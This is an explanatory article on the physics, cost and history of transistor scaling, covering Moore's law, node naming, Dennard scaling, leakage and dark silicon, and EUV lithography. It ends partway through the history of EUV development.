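# The rising cost and research effort of transistor scaling near atomic dimensions

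## What transistor scaling is and how it is measured

Transistor scaling means making transistors smaller so that more fit on a piece of silicon. Chipmakers have done this for about sixty years. The Intel 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. The largest graphics processors now have more than 200 billion. Over those decades, each generation came to need more expensive machines and more researchers than the one before. Parts of a transistor are now only a few dozen atoms thick. It is hard to say how fast the technology is still advancing, mostly because people measure several different things and call them all by the same name.

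### Transistors, wafers and the firms that make them

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current enters through one region of silicon, the source, and leaves through another, the drain, after crossing the channel between them. A very thin insulating layer separates the channel from an electrode called the gate. When a voltage is applied to the gate, its electric field passes through the insulator and draws charge into the channel, which lets current flow from source to drain. Without the voltage, the current stops or nearly stops. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, such as a circuit whose output is on only if both of its inputs are on. A processor is made of an enormous number of logic gates.

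A plant builds transistors together, layer by layer, on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is now 300 mm across. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. The wiring goes on top, also in layers. A saw then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies, and a die in its package is a chip. The yield is the share of dies that work. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in a 2003 talk that a wafer in 1959 had about 200 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth were good. He also recalled that the main argument for the type of circuit now in universal use had been its simplicity, since it needed only five masks, though by 2003 it needed 25.

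Designing a chip and making it are mostly separate businesses. Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures to order. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. *TSMC to Lead Rivals at 2-nm Node, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) lists all four designers among the expected first customers for TSMC's newest process. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Foundries buy their machines from toolmakers such as ASML, which builds lithography machines, and Applied Materials, whose equipment deposits and etches the chip's layers. Research centres like imec in Belgium work on processes a decade or more ahead. Work at any of these organisations may make a chip denser, which complicates counting the researchers behind the improvement.

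### What Moore's law refers to

Moore published his prediction in *Electronics* magazine on 19 April 1965, under the title "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits" (Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, *What is Moore's Law?*). He was then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He projected that the number of components on a chip would rise from about 60 to about 60,000 in ten years, doubling roughly every year. Moore later said he had never expected the projection to be precise, and that his real point had been that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

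In 1975 Moore revised his prediction, saying the yearly doubling would continue for another five years and then slow to a doubling every two years. He expected the five more years because of a new kind of memory he had seen in the laboratory. The memory did not succeed and the slowdown came immediately, but the two-year rate was about right, and it is what most people now mean by Moore's law. Moore told an audience in 2003 that he "never said 18 months", the figure still found in popular accounts. It came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was estimating how fast processor performance would improve.

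House's figure is one example of how loosely people use the term "Moore's law". They apply it to four quantities: transistors per chip, transistor density (transistors per square millimetre), cost per transistor, and performance. Moore's own law concerns only transistors per chip, and the term has that meaning here.

The number of transistors on a chip depends on the chip's size as well as its transistor density. By Moore's figures, manufacturers had for many years halved the dimensions of their features about every six years, which quadrupled density in that time, a doubling every three years. Counts that double every two years rise eightfold in six years, so about a factor of two had to come from larger chips and cleverer layouts. Around 2000, new process generations began to arrive every two years instead of every three, and for a while density gains alone could keep up with Moore's law.

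Cost and performance each changed at their own rate. The average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar over the 35 years before Moore's talk. Whether it still falls depends on wafer prices as much as on density. Intel's processors had gained five or six orders of magnitude in performance since 1971, doubling about every 20 months. While all four measures were improving quickly, treating them as one did little harm. They diverged in the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors stopped running faster at the same power. Since then, people who disagree about whether Moore's law is dead may all have correct numbers, because they are using different measures.

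### Node names and real dimensions

Manufacturers sell each process generation as a node, with a name that looks like a length, such as "3 nm", "2 nm", or Intel's 18A, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. The number was once a real measurement. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* reports that it has not matched the gate length or anything else on the chip since about the 22 and 28 nm generation. Node names are also inconsistent between companies. Intel's "10 nm" had about the same density as TSMC's and Samsung's "7 nm".

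Engineers measure scaling by pitches instead. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next. Chip designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows of fixed height, so multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a unit of area for calculating density. Angstronomics gives a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm for TSMC's N7, or about 13,700 square nanometres.

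Intel's 18A is the best-documented process of the 2 nm class. Intel (2026) gives its gate pitch as 50 nm and its cell heights as 180 and 160 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gives the pitch of its lowest wiring layer as 32 nm. TSMC has disclosed much less about its 2 nm process, N2. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complains that the company's conference paper on N2 contained no pitches, but judges the process the densest in its class, ahead of Intel's and Samsung's. A roadmap table reproduced by Wccftech lists a minimum wiring pitch of 24 to 26 nm for N2. For the previous generation, TSMC disclosed a gate pitch of 45 nm, which WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* called the tightest any foundry had reported.

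Gate length is harder to determine because neither company publishes it for these processes. It must be well below the pitch, since the pitch also includes the metal contact and two insulating spacers, as described in SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling*. It is also surely more than 6 nm. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel's researchers reached that length in experimental transistors with a 45 nm pitch and presented the result as evidence that silicon could serve future nodes. A fair guess is 10 to 20 nm.

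In this class of process, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. In *Next Generation Gate-all-around Device Design for Continued Scaling Beyond 2 nm Logic* (2023), Vyas, Zhao and colleagues at Applied Materials modelled a transistor with typical 2 nm design rules and three sheets, each 5 nm thick.

A silicon crystal repeats itself every 0.543 nm, a distance known as the lattice constant. That gives a natural ruler:

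| Dimension | Size | Lattice constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch, Intel 18A | 50 nm | 92 |
| Metal pitch, Intel 18A, lowest layer | 32 nm | 59 |
| Gate length, 2 nm class (a guess) | 10–20 nm | 18–37 |
| Channel thickness, model of Vyas and colleagues | 5 nm | 9 |
| "18A" read as a length | 1.8 nm | 3 |

Each repeating unit of the crystal contains four layers of atoms, so a 5 nm sheet is about 37 atomic layers thick, and adding or removing one layer changes its thickness by almost 3%. Intel's experimental transistors still conducted well at 3 nm, or 22 layers, but Lammers reports that in thinner sheets electrons scattered off the surfaces, which reduced conduction.

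Leakage through the insulating layer became a problem much earlier. By 2003 the layer was a couple of nanometres thick, only a few molecules, and electrons were tunnelling through it. "You can't go much further than that", Moore said, and then presented an experimental alternative, a different material that could be thicker and still let the gate control the channel. It cut the leakage current a hundredfold.

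Node names match these dimensions less with each generation. By the dimensions that Tom's Hardware lists, the unit area of Intel's high-performance cells fell from about 24,400 square nanometres at Intel 7 to 9,000 at Intel 18A, a factor of 2.7. If the names were lengths, the area would have fallen about fifteenfold. Between Intel 3 and 18A, the gate pitch stayed at 50 nm and the metal pitch rose from 30 to 32 nm. Density still rose by about 30%, because Intel cut the height of its densest cells from 210 to 160 nm. Much of what the industry calls shrinking now consists of fitting parts of similar size into a shorter cell.

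Imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking at the A10 node in 2030, while node names continue down to 0.3 nm, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026). That length is a little over half of silicon's lattice constant, and no one proposes to build a transistor that small.

### How fast density and counts are growing

The industry's common roadmap, IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), set a target of cutting chip area by at least 30% per node, with a new node every two to three years. A 30% cut raises density 1.43 times, so density would double every four to six years, much more slowly than under Moore's law. The roadmap also expected pitches to stop shrinking around 2028.

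TSMC's recent density gains are smaller. Its N2 process, which entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 according to TechSpot, is about 1.15 times as dense as its predecessor, N3E. Tom's Hardware puts A16 at 1.07 to 1.10 times the density of the improved version of N2. TSMC (2026) promises a density gain of 1.02 to 1.03 times for N2U, due in 2028, and an area 6% smaller than A14's for A13, due in 2029, a year after A14. Small gains are to be expected from N2U and A13, which refine existing nodes and reuse their design rules. But the step from N3E to N2 was a full generation, with a new type of transistor. At 1.15 times per generation, doubling density would take five generations, or at least a decade if each takes two years or more.

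TSMC's density figure understates the improvement in logic circuits because it describes a mixed chip of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. Memory and analog circuits have been shrinking little or not at all. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, found that the memory cells of N3E are no smaller than those of N5, which is a full generation older. If only the logic shrinks and its density rises by half, a chip with 50 square millimetres of logic and 50 of everything else goes from 100 square millimetres to about 83, so its overall density rises by a factor of 1.2. Real chips contain all three kinds of circuit, though, so the mixed figure describes the gain their buyers get.

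On 17 November 2026, MIT released a public database that contains much more data on transistors per chip than was previously available. It covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers, and GPUs, the graphics processors that now also do most AI work. The database grew out of a collection that the analyst Jonathan Koomey and a colleague, Zachary Schmidt, had started about five years earlier from older datasets (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presented the first result a month before the release. Koomey took the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025, fitted a trend line and compared it with a doubling every two years. Koomey concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

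Other counts fit a two-year doubling better. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* finds that processors from 1971 to 2021 stayed close to that rate. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* projects a doubling every two years from the 4004 and gets 54 billion transistors in 2020, the number in Nvidia's A100. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated regression on Wikipedia's table of microprocessors, finds a doubling time of 2.12 years for 1970 to 2026. The doubling time is 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 in the later half, but the difference is not statistically significant.

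The Wikipedia regression is weak evidence because its table wasn't compiled as a sample and includes chips for being notable. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, since Koomey averages over the CPUs of a given year, while TechInsights picked a record-holding GPU. Record chips can stay on the trend line while ordinary ones fall below it, if the record chips gain transistors by some means other than density.

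Extending the TechInsights calculation to 2024 gives about 218 billion transistors. Nvidia's B100 of that year comes close with 208 billion, according to the list in PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025*, but it consists of two dies joined to work as one, each with 104 billion transistors, as Surf Wiki notes. The A100, released four years earlier, had 54 billion on a single die. The count per die therefore roughly doubled in four years, while Moore's law predicts a fourfold rise. Because both chips use dies close to the maximum possible size, this is close to a direct measurement of the growth in density.

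The lithography machine limits die size because it exposes one field of roughly 26 by 33 mm at a time. This area is called the reticle limit. Large dies also have lower yields, because a single defect can ruin a whole die. Designers therefore put several dies side by side in a package, connected by wiring dense enough for software to treat them as one processor. TSMC now makes such packages at 5.5 times the reticle limit and plans one at 14 times for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies plus stacks of memory. Going from two dies to ten multiplies the transistor count by five without changing transistor density. Cerebras leaves the wafer nearly whole, making a single chip with 4 trillion transistors.

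Moore's law can continue for some years if several dies together count as one chip. But ten dies take up ten times the wafer area of one and draw roughly ten times the power, whereas doubling the density puts twice as many transistors on the same area of silicon.

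## Why smaller transistors stopped running faster at the same power

Until the mid-2000s, a chipmaker who doubled transistor density also got faster transistors, and in principle the chip ran no hotter. Engineers call the rule behind this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Dennard (1981) recalled that the work began in 1970, when IBM set up a small group to prepare for finer lithography. The rule requires voltage to fall as transistors shrink. Around 2004 the voltage almost stopped falling, for a reason related to heat rather than to the difficulty of making smaller transistors.

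### Dennard's rule

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it goes on working as before. An engineer divides every length by the same factor, κ (kappa), including the thickness of the gate insulator and the depth of the source and drain. The engineer also divides the voltages by κ and multiplies the concentration of dopants, the impurity atoms that give silicon its mobile charge, by κ. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so shrinking both together leaves the field unchanged throughout the device. Electrons then move at their old speed over a shorter path.

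The IBM group tested this with κ = 5, comparing transistors that had a 100 nm thick gate insulator with others that had a 20 nm one. When they plotted the small transistor's current and voltage on axes reduced by a factor of five, the curves nearly matched those of the large one.

The effect on power takes a few more steps. Processors since the 1980s have used a type of circuit called CMOS, which draws power almost only when it switches. To switch, a logic gate charges its output and the attached wire up to the supply voltage V, and later drains the charge away. The charge needed per volt is the capacitance C. Each round of charging and draining turns an energy of CV² into heat, so at f rounds per second the power is CV²f. Scaling by κ changes each term:

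1. Capacitance falls by κ. It is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, and the area falls by κ² while the thickness falls by κ.
2. Frequency rises by κ. The time to switch is the charge to be moved, CV, divided by the current I. The current per unit of channel width stays the same and the width falls by κ, so I falls by κ. C and V each fall by κ too, which leaves the time shorter by κ.
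3. Power per transistor falls by κ², since (1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ².
4. Density rises by κ², so power per unit of area does not change.

κ has typically been 1.4 for one process generation, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The table applies the rule with that value, then does the same with the voltage held fixed.

| Quantity | Dennard's rule | κ = 1.4 | κ = 1.4, voltage fixed |
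|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 | 1 |
| Frequency | κ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |

With the voltage fixed, power per unit of area doubles each generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, derived the same result and called it a severe cooling challenge. If designers also hold the clock rate steady, power per transistor falls to 0.71 times its previous value, but the number of transistors doubles, so the chip still draws 1.4 times as much power as before.

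The 1974 paper also showed that shrinking wires does not speed up the signals they carry. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section, so it rises by a factor of κ. Its capacitance falls by the same factor. The signal delay depends on the product of the two, so it stays the same. As transistors got faster, the wires between them accounted for a growing share of the total delay.

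Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rule exactly. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues traced the supply voltage of microprocessors over two decades. It stayed at 5 V for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, because new chips had to work with existing systems. It then fell in proportion to feature size until about the 130 nm generation. Even so, power per unit of area rose thirtyfold over the period. Designers doubled the clock rate in each generation, while Dennard's rule would have raised it by a factor of only 1.4. They got the rest of the increase by doing less work in each clock cycle. According to the National Research Council, a cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Partly because of these design choices, processors were already close to the limits of cooling when the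 voltage stopped falling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between them. With a supply of 1 V and a threshold of 0.3 V, the difference is 0.7 V. Halving the supply without lowering the threshold reduces the difference to 0.2 V.

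Lowering the threshold increases leakage, the current that flows when the transistor is meant to be off. An off transistor is an energy barrier between source and drain. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to get over. Their share falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, on a scale set by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Dividing by the electron's charge q turns this into a voltage, kT/q, which is about 26 millivolts (mV) at room temperature. Leakage is then proportional to

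exp(−V_th / (α × kT/q))

where V_th is the threshold voltage and α measures how well the gate controls the barrier. Perfect control means α = 1. In that case leakage changes tenfold for every 60 mV of threshold voltage, because 26 mV times the natural logarithm of 10 is 60 mV. No length appears in kT/q, so a smaller transistor has the same limit as a large one.

If leakage rises tenfold for every 60 mV cut in threshold voltage, a 100 mV cut multiplies it by 10^(100/60), or about 46. Leakage in real transistors rises less steeply. The National Research Council gives a typical α of 1.3, which means 78 mV per factor of ten at room temperature, so a 100 mV cut multiplies leakage by about 19. It also gives a rule of thumb of tenfold per 100 mV. That rule fits a chip at operating temperature, since at 100 °C kT/q is 32 mV and an α of 1.3 gives 96 mV per factor of ten.

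This did not matter for a long time because thresholds started high, at around 800 mV. Based on the National Research Council's figures, a hundred million switched-off transistors, each a micrometre wide, together leak about one microampere at an 800 mV threshold, which is negligible. At 200 mV, they leak about one ampere. Lowering the threshold by another 100 mV raises the leakage to about ten amperes, which wastes about 10 watts on a 1 V supply.

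By the 90 nm generation, leakage was a large enough part of total power that designers had to optimise the threshold voltage. Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a simple 90 nm circuit at several supply voltages. It was 182 mV at a 1 V supply and 321 mV at 0.55 V, so lowering the supply now slowed the circuit both directly and by requiring a higher threshold. At the best settings, leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar likewise concluded that, for high-performance chips at 1 to 1.2 V, lowering the supply and threshold voltages again in the next generation would increase the power needed for the same performance.

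Dennard had seen the problem in 1974. He and his IBM colleagues noted that a small transistor turns off with the same steepness as a large one, and that this steepness "does not scale as desired". They considered dividing the temperature by κ as well, which for κ = 5 would mean running the chip at about 60 kelvin. They rejected the idea because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would upset the scaling of the current, and because they wanted devices for room temperature and above. They were mainly worried about memory chips, which store each bit as a small charge that can leak away, and did not predict that processors would run into the same problem thirty years later. The National Research Council considered cooling in 2011 and found that, for small and middle-sized systems, the cost of refrigeration usually far exceeds the gain.

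A different material does not remove the limit either. Transistors made from nanotubes or graphene also work by raising and lowering an energy barrier, so the same exponential applies to them. The National Research Council cites a comparison of exotic materials in which the best one improved on silicon by a factor of only about two at the same power. Devices that work on other principles could do better in theory. One type lets electrons tunnel through a barrier instead of climbing over it, but its currents tend to be small, which makes it slow. Another is a microscopic mechanical relay, whose contacts may stick together. In the previous power crisis, in the 1980s, chips built with an older type of circuit became too hot. The industry could switch to CMOS, which had been invented in 1963 and used roughly a tenth of the power, but it had no such replacement in 2004.

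### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

Dennard's rule also requires a thinner gate insulator in each generation. Between the early 1970s and 2006, engineers thinned it by a factor of about 100. Dennard, Cai and Kumar used a 1.15 nm layer of silicon dioxide in a design study. Thinning that layer by another factor of 1.4 for the next generation would have removed about a third of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom.

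At this thickness, electrons can cross the insulator even though they lack the energy to get over it. In quantum mechanics, an electron's position is spread out, and when the insulator is thin enough, a small part of that spread extends to the far side. The chance of crossing rises exponentially as the insulator thins. This leakage runs between the gate and the channel, so raising the threshold voltage does not stop it. Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote that thinning had ended "unless a high-κ solution succeeds".

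The κ in that phrase is the insulator's dielectric constant, not the scaling factor, and engineers usually write "high-k". The gate controls the channel through its capacitance, which is proportional to the dielectric constant divided by the insulator's thickness. The constant is about 4 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium oxide. So in principle, 5 nm of hafnium oxide can give the gate as much control as 1 nm of silicon dioxide, while electrons have to tunnel five times as far. Intel began selling processors with hafnium-based insulators in late 2007. The experimental material Moore showed in 2003 was of this kind.

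High-k insulators made further shrinking possible, but neither they nor the FinFET, a later transistor shape, changed the 60 mV limit. The FinFET brings α closer to 1 but cannot reduce it below 1. Rambus quotes Intel's Mark Bohr, who counted both among the inventions chipmakers had needed since Dennard's simple rules stopped being sufficient.

### Intel changes course

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 desktop processors, and Jayhawk, a server chip with the same design. *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported that the company would instead bring forward chips with two cores, or complete processors, on one piece of silicon.

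An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that the advantages of two cores were becoming clearer. A few days later, in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, attributed the "right-hand turn" to thermal considerations and said, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." Both accounts can be true, since a chip can be possible to make but too hot to sell. But Otellini's is more believable, because it was awkward for him to admit and because 150 W exceeds the practical limit for cooling a processor with air, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 W.

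The old approach to performance had also become very wasteful. The National Research Council reports that, with the effect of better manufacturing removed, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as Intel's i486 of 1989 but used 23 times the power. Across Intel's designs between the two, power consumption rose as performance^1.73. The same relation explains why using several cores is appealing. A core designed for half the performance needs 0.5^1.73, or 30%, of the power, so two of them can match the original core with 60% of its power. To do so, they need a program that can divide its work between them, and many programs can't.

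Later that year Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and announced a 3.8 GHz version instead, according to a news report reposted as *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*. By August 2005, after years of promoting clock speed, the company was switching to performance per watt as the measure of its products (Spooner, 2005).

Clock rates have risen little since 2004. Intel's first Pentium, in 1993, ran at up to 66 MHz on a 5 V supply. By late 2004 the Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 GHz, nearly 60 times as fast, and high-performance chips of its generation ran at about a quarter of the voltage. Today's fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4, and large data-centre GPUs run at around 2 GHz. Danowitz and colleagues point out that a modern processor adjusts its voltage within a range, which makes supply voltages harder to state. Logic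 in the newest processes typically runs at around 0.7 V, and desktop chips go above 1 V at their highest speeds. Voltage has therefore fallen by a little under half at best since 2004, compared with three quarters in the decade before.

### Dark silicon

Transistor counts kept rising after 2004 because designers stopped raising the clock rate and left more of the chip idle. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip. That is right if all the transistors keep switching at ever higher rates.

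Computer scientists call the idle part dark silicon. In an interview with MIRI, a research institute, Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defined it as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits. In the best-known study of it, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) tried to predict how large that fraction would become. They used data on 152 processors to find the least power and area that a core needs for a given performance. They then projected these minimums from the 45 nm generation to 8 nm, using the industry's roadmap, and searched for the best mix of cores for a set of highly parallel programs.

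"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" projected that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to be powered off at 22 nm, and more than half at 8 nm. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9 times, compared with 32 times if performance doubled in each of five generations. The shortfall arises because the number of transistors would grow faster than the power used by each one would fall. Under the roadmap's projections, a transistor at 8 nm would use 12% of the power of one at 45 nm, but five generations would put 32 times as many on the same area. Running all of them at full speed would take 0.12 × 32, or about 3.8 times the original power.

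Other estimates varied widely. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, estimated that 80% of a chip would be dark by the 5 nm generation if power budgets stayed at the 28 nm level. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that cores did not have to go dark at all. The percentages are hard to check against real chips, partly because designers can run every core slowly, an approach called dim silicon, instead of switching some off. Power budgets have also grown. The largest data-centre GPUs now draw around 1,000 W, far above the old limit for a desktop processor, and many systems that use them are liquid-cooled.

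The roadmap projected that 8 nm transistors would allow 3.85 times the clock rate of 45 nm transistors. The fastest processor in the 45 nm sample ran at 3.2 GHz, so this implied about 12 GHz. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also considered a more cautious projection of 1.34 times, or 4.3 GHz. Today's desktop chips reach 6 GHz, which is much closer to the cautious figure, so the industry's planners were still too optimistic about speed six years after Intel had changed course.

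Designers used transistors that could not run all the time to build circuits for single tasks, such as decoding video. Such a circuit wastes far less energy than a general-purpose processor and can stay off when not needed. The National Research Council compared chips made with similar manufacturing processes and found that the specialised ones were about a thousand times as energy-efficient. It also cites an estimate that a supercomputer for climate models would need 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with general-purpose processors. The obstacle was the cost of designing a specialised chip, typically $20 million to $50 million at the time.

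Horowitz and colleagues had explained that the fastest circuit designers could build would almost certainly use too much power, so designers had to aim for efficiency instead. Designers could not change kT/q, a known obstacle since 1974, but they could choose how many cores a chip had, what each circuit was for and when it was switched on. Most of the later gains in performance per watt that did not come from smaller transistors came from choices like these.

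## Printing smaller features with extreme ultraviolet light

Heat limited how fast transistors could switch, but by the mid-2000s chipmakers also had a separate problem printing them smaller. Their best machines used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and they wanted features several times smaller than that. At first they managed this by printing single layers in several passes. Since 2019 they have also used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, a technology that took more than thirty years and many billions of dollars to develop. The newest EUV machines cost about $380 million each, and chipmakers disagree about when they are worth the price.

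### The resolution formula

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, which equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and ASML gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit of k₁.

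The limit exists because a fine pattern splits light into beams, and the angle between them widens as the lines get closer together. A single beam lights the wafer evenly, so the optics must collect at least two for any lines to appear. For a pitch p, the sines of two neighbouring beams' angles differ by wavelength/p. The optics accept sines from −NA to +NA, a range of 2 × NA, so the finest printable pitch is wavelength / (2 × NA), and half that pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

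Engineers get close to the limit by controlling the angles at which light reaches the mask and by distorting the mask pattern so that it prints correctly on the wafer. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an illuminator that controls these angles with 4,000 separately adjustable mirrors. A k₁ of about 0.3 is realistic in production.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch, k₁ = 0.3 | Pitch, k₁ = 0.3 | Pitch, k₁ = 0.25 |
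|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 86 nm | 71 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12.3 nm | 24.5 nm | 20.5 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7.4 nm | 14.7 nm | 12.3 nm |

An NA above 1 is impossible in air. Immersion machines reach 1.35 by keeping a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML introduced this method in 2003. Burn Lin, a TSMC researcher, had recommended it, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). ASML's rival Nikon tried 157 nm light instead. Ordinary lens glass absorbs light at that wavelength, so Nikon had to make lenses from a brittle crystal. It abandoned the project in 2005.

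EUV light has a fourteenth the wavelength of the 193 nm light used in immersion machines, but EUV machines print only 3.5 times as finely because their optics gather a much narrower cone of light. *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* (Killian, 2026) gives practical pitch limits of about 26 nm for EUV and 16 nm for High-NA, which correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32. The tightest wiring in today's 2 nm class has a pitch of 32 nm at Intel and a reported 24 to 26 nm at TSMC, close to the single-exposure limit of an ordinary EUV machine.

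### Multiple patterning

A chipmaker can print finer features than the formula allows by dividing a layer among several exposures. In the simplest version, two masks each carry every other line. The plant prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Each exposure has to resolve only twice the final pitch. But the second set must land exactly in the middle of the gaps, because any misalignment makes one gap too wide and the next too narrow.

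Self-aligned double patterning avoids that risk. The plant prints lines at a wide pitch, deposits a thin film over them and etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. The spacing between these walls depends mainly on the width of the original line and the thickness of the film. The method produces only long, uniform lines, so further exposures have to cut them to length and add any wider features.

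Halving the immersion pitch at a k₁ of 0.3 gives 43 nm, and halving it again gives 21 nm. In principle, chipmakers could therefore have done without EUV for a long time, but they would have needed many more steps. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) quotes an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet light and nine with EUV.

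Each added lithography step takes machine time, usually requires another mask, and can introduce defects. If each step leaves 99% of dies free of new defects, 91% of dies are still good after nine steps, but only 71% are after 34. Intel relied on multiple patterning instead of EUV for its 10 nm generation, which arrived years late. In *TSMC waits, Intel pays for high-NA EUV*, Raaijmakers (2026) counts this choice among the biggest blunders in the industry's history.

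### Inside an EUV machine

No practical laser emits light of 13.5 nm at the power a chip plant needs, so the machine makes it from tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber every second. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives 60,000 per second for the latest commercial machines. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet with two pulses. The first flattens it, and the second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma is about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits EUV light.

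Very little of the laser's energy becomes useful light. heise online's *EUV Lithography* puts the lasers' power at up to 40 kilowatts, and TechSpot puts the EUV light in recent models at 600 watts, which is 1.5% of that. For years the share was much lower, and it determined how many wafers the machine could print per hour. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, reports that ASML needed 250 watts to reach 125 wafers an hour. The model it shipped in 2013 started with 15% of its target power, according to Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*. The exploding droplets also coated the mirror that collects the light with tin. Engineers from ASML and TSMC reduced the coating by making the droplets about half as large without losing light.

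Mirrors carry the light from there on, because glass absorbs it. Air absorbs it too, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum, and engineers had to find materials that do not give off gas and contaminate the optics. Ordinary metal mirrors reflect almost no EUV light, so the German optics company Zeiss makes mirrors with more than 100 thin layers. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are the right thickness for the reflections to reinforce one another. Even so, a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and about 3% is left after ten reflections. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the largest are smooth to within tens of picometres, a fraction of the width of an atom.

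The mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. More mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. A flaw in the layers under the pattern, or a dust particle on the mask, can appear on every die the mask prints. In the mid-2000s, the industry still listed making defect-free masks and protecting them among its unsolved problems.

On the wafer, the light hits the resist, a light-sensitive coating. EUV photons knock electrons loose in the resist, which sets off chemical changes that let a developer liquid wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. The resist has to react to the small amount of light that remains after the mirrors and still produce sharp edges.

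A complete machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers and weighs 180 tonnes. VerWey cites a report that ASML makes only 15% of it in-house.

### From the first images to volume production

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s. When he presented them in 1986, his audience did not believe that he had formed an image by bending X-rays. Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government that year and got an extremely negative review. The reviewers thought silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres, but chipmakers were making smaller ones less than twenty years later.

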